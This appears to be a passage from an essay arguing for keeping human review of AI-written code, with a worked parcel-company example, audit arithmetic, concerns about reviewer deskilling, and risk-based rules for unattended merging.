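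This is a good argument against making an overworked person the only check, or paying for a meaningless signature. It does not show that people add nothing when they have time to read. In the example, 200 full human reviews caught three defects that the machine missed, and a well-chosen 200 might include the one with the door codes. The company also controls how much code it merges, so if it cannot check its AI systems' output, it can slow them down or ask for smaller changes.

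Without human review, it is also hard to tell how well the machine works. Suppose the company has a person audit a random 100 of the 1,000 changes after the machine has passed them. The machine missed 14 defects, so the sample would contain 1.4 on average. People would catch only five of the 14, so the auditor would find 0.5 on average, and most such audits would find nothing. Tests with planted defects and records of later failures would give better evidence, but somebody has to design the tests and trace the failures.

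People may also lose the skill they need for the reviews they still do. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes a possible cycle in which reviewers read less closely because of the volume of AI-written code, learn less from it and become worse at reviewing the next change. Sending reviewers only the hardest changes could make this worse, because they would get no practice on ordinary ones. Other developers in the same collection say reading AI-written code has taught them to notice subtle bugs. These are practitioners' opinions, and nobody has yet measured which effect is larger. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports little evidence on how teams turn such concerns into rules for reviewing AI-written changes.

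A rule for unattended merging should depend at least on how much harm a change could do and how easily the team could reverse it. The parcel company might let the machine approve a spelling correction in an error message without human review, but require a person to read any change to what appears on a label. The rule should be based on the files that changed rather than the programmer's description, because a pull request called "fix spelling" can also change the label.
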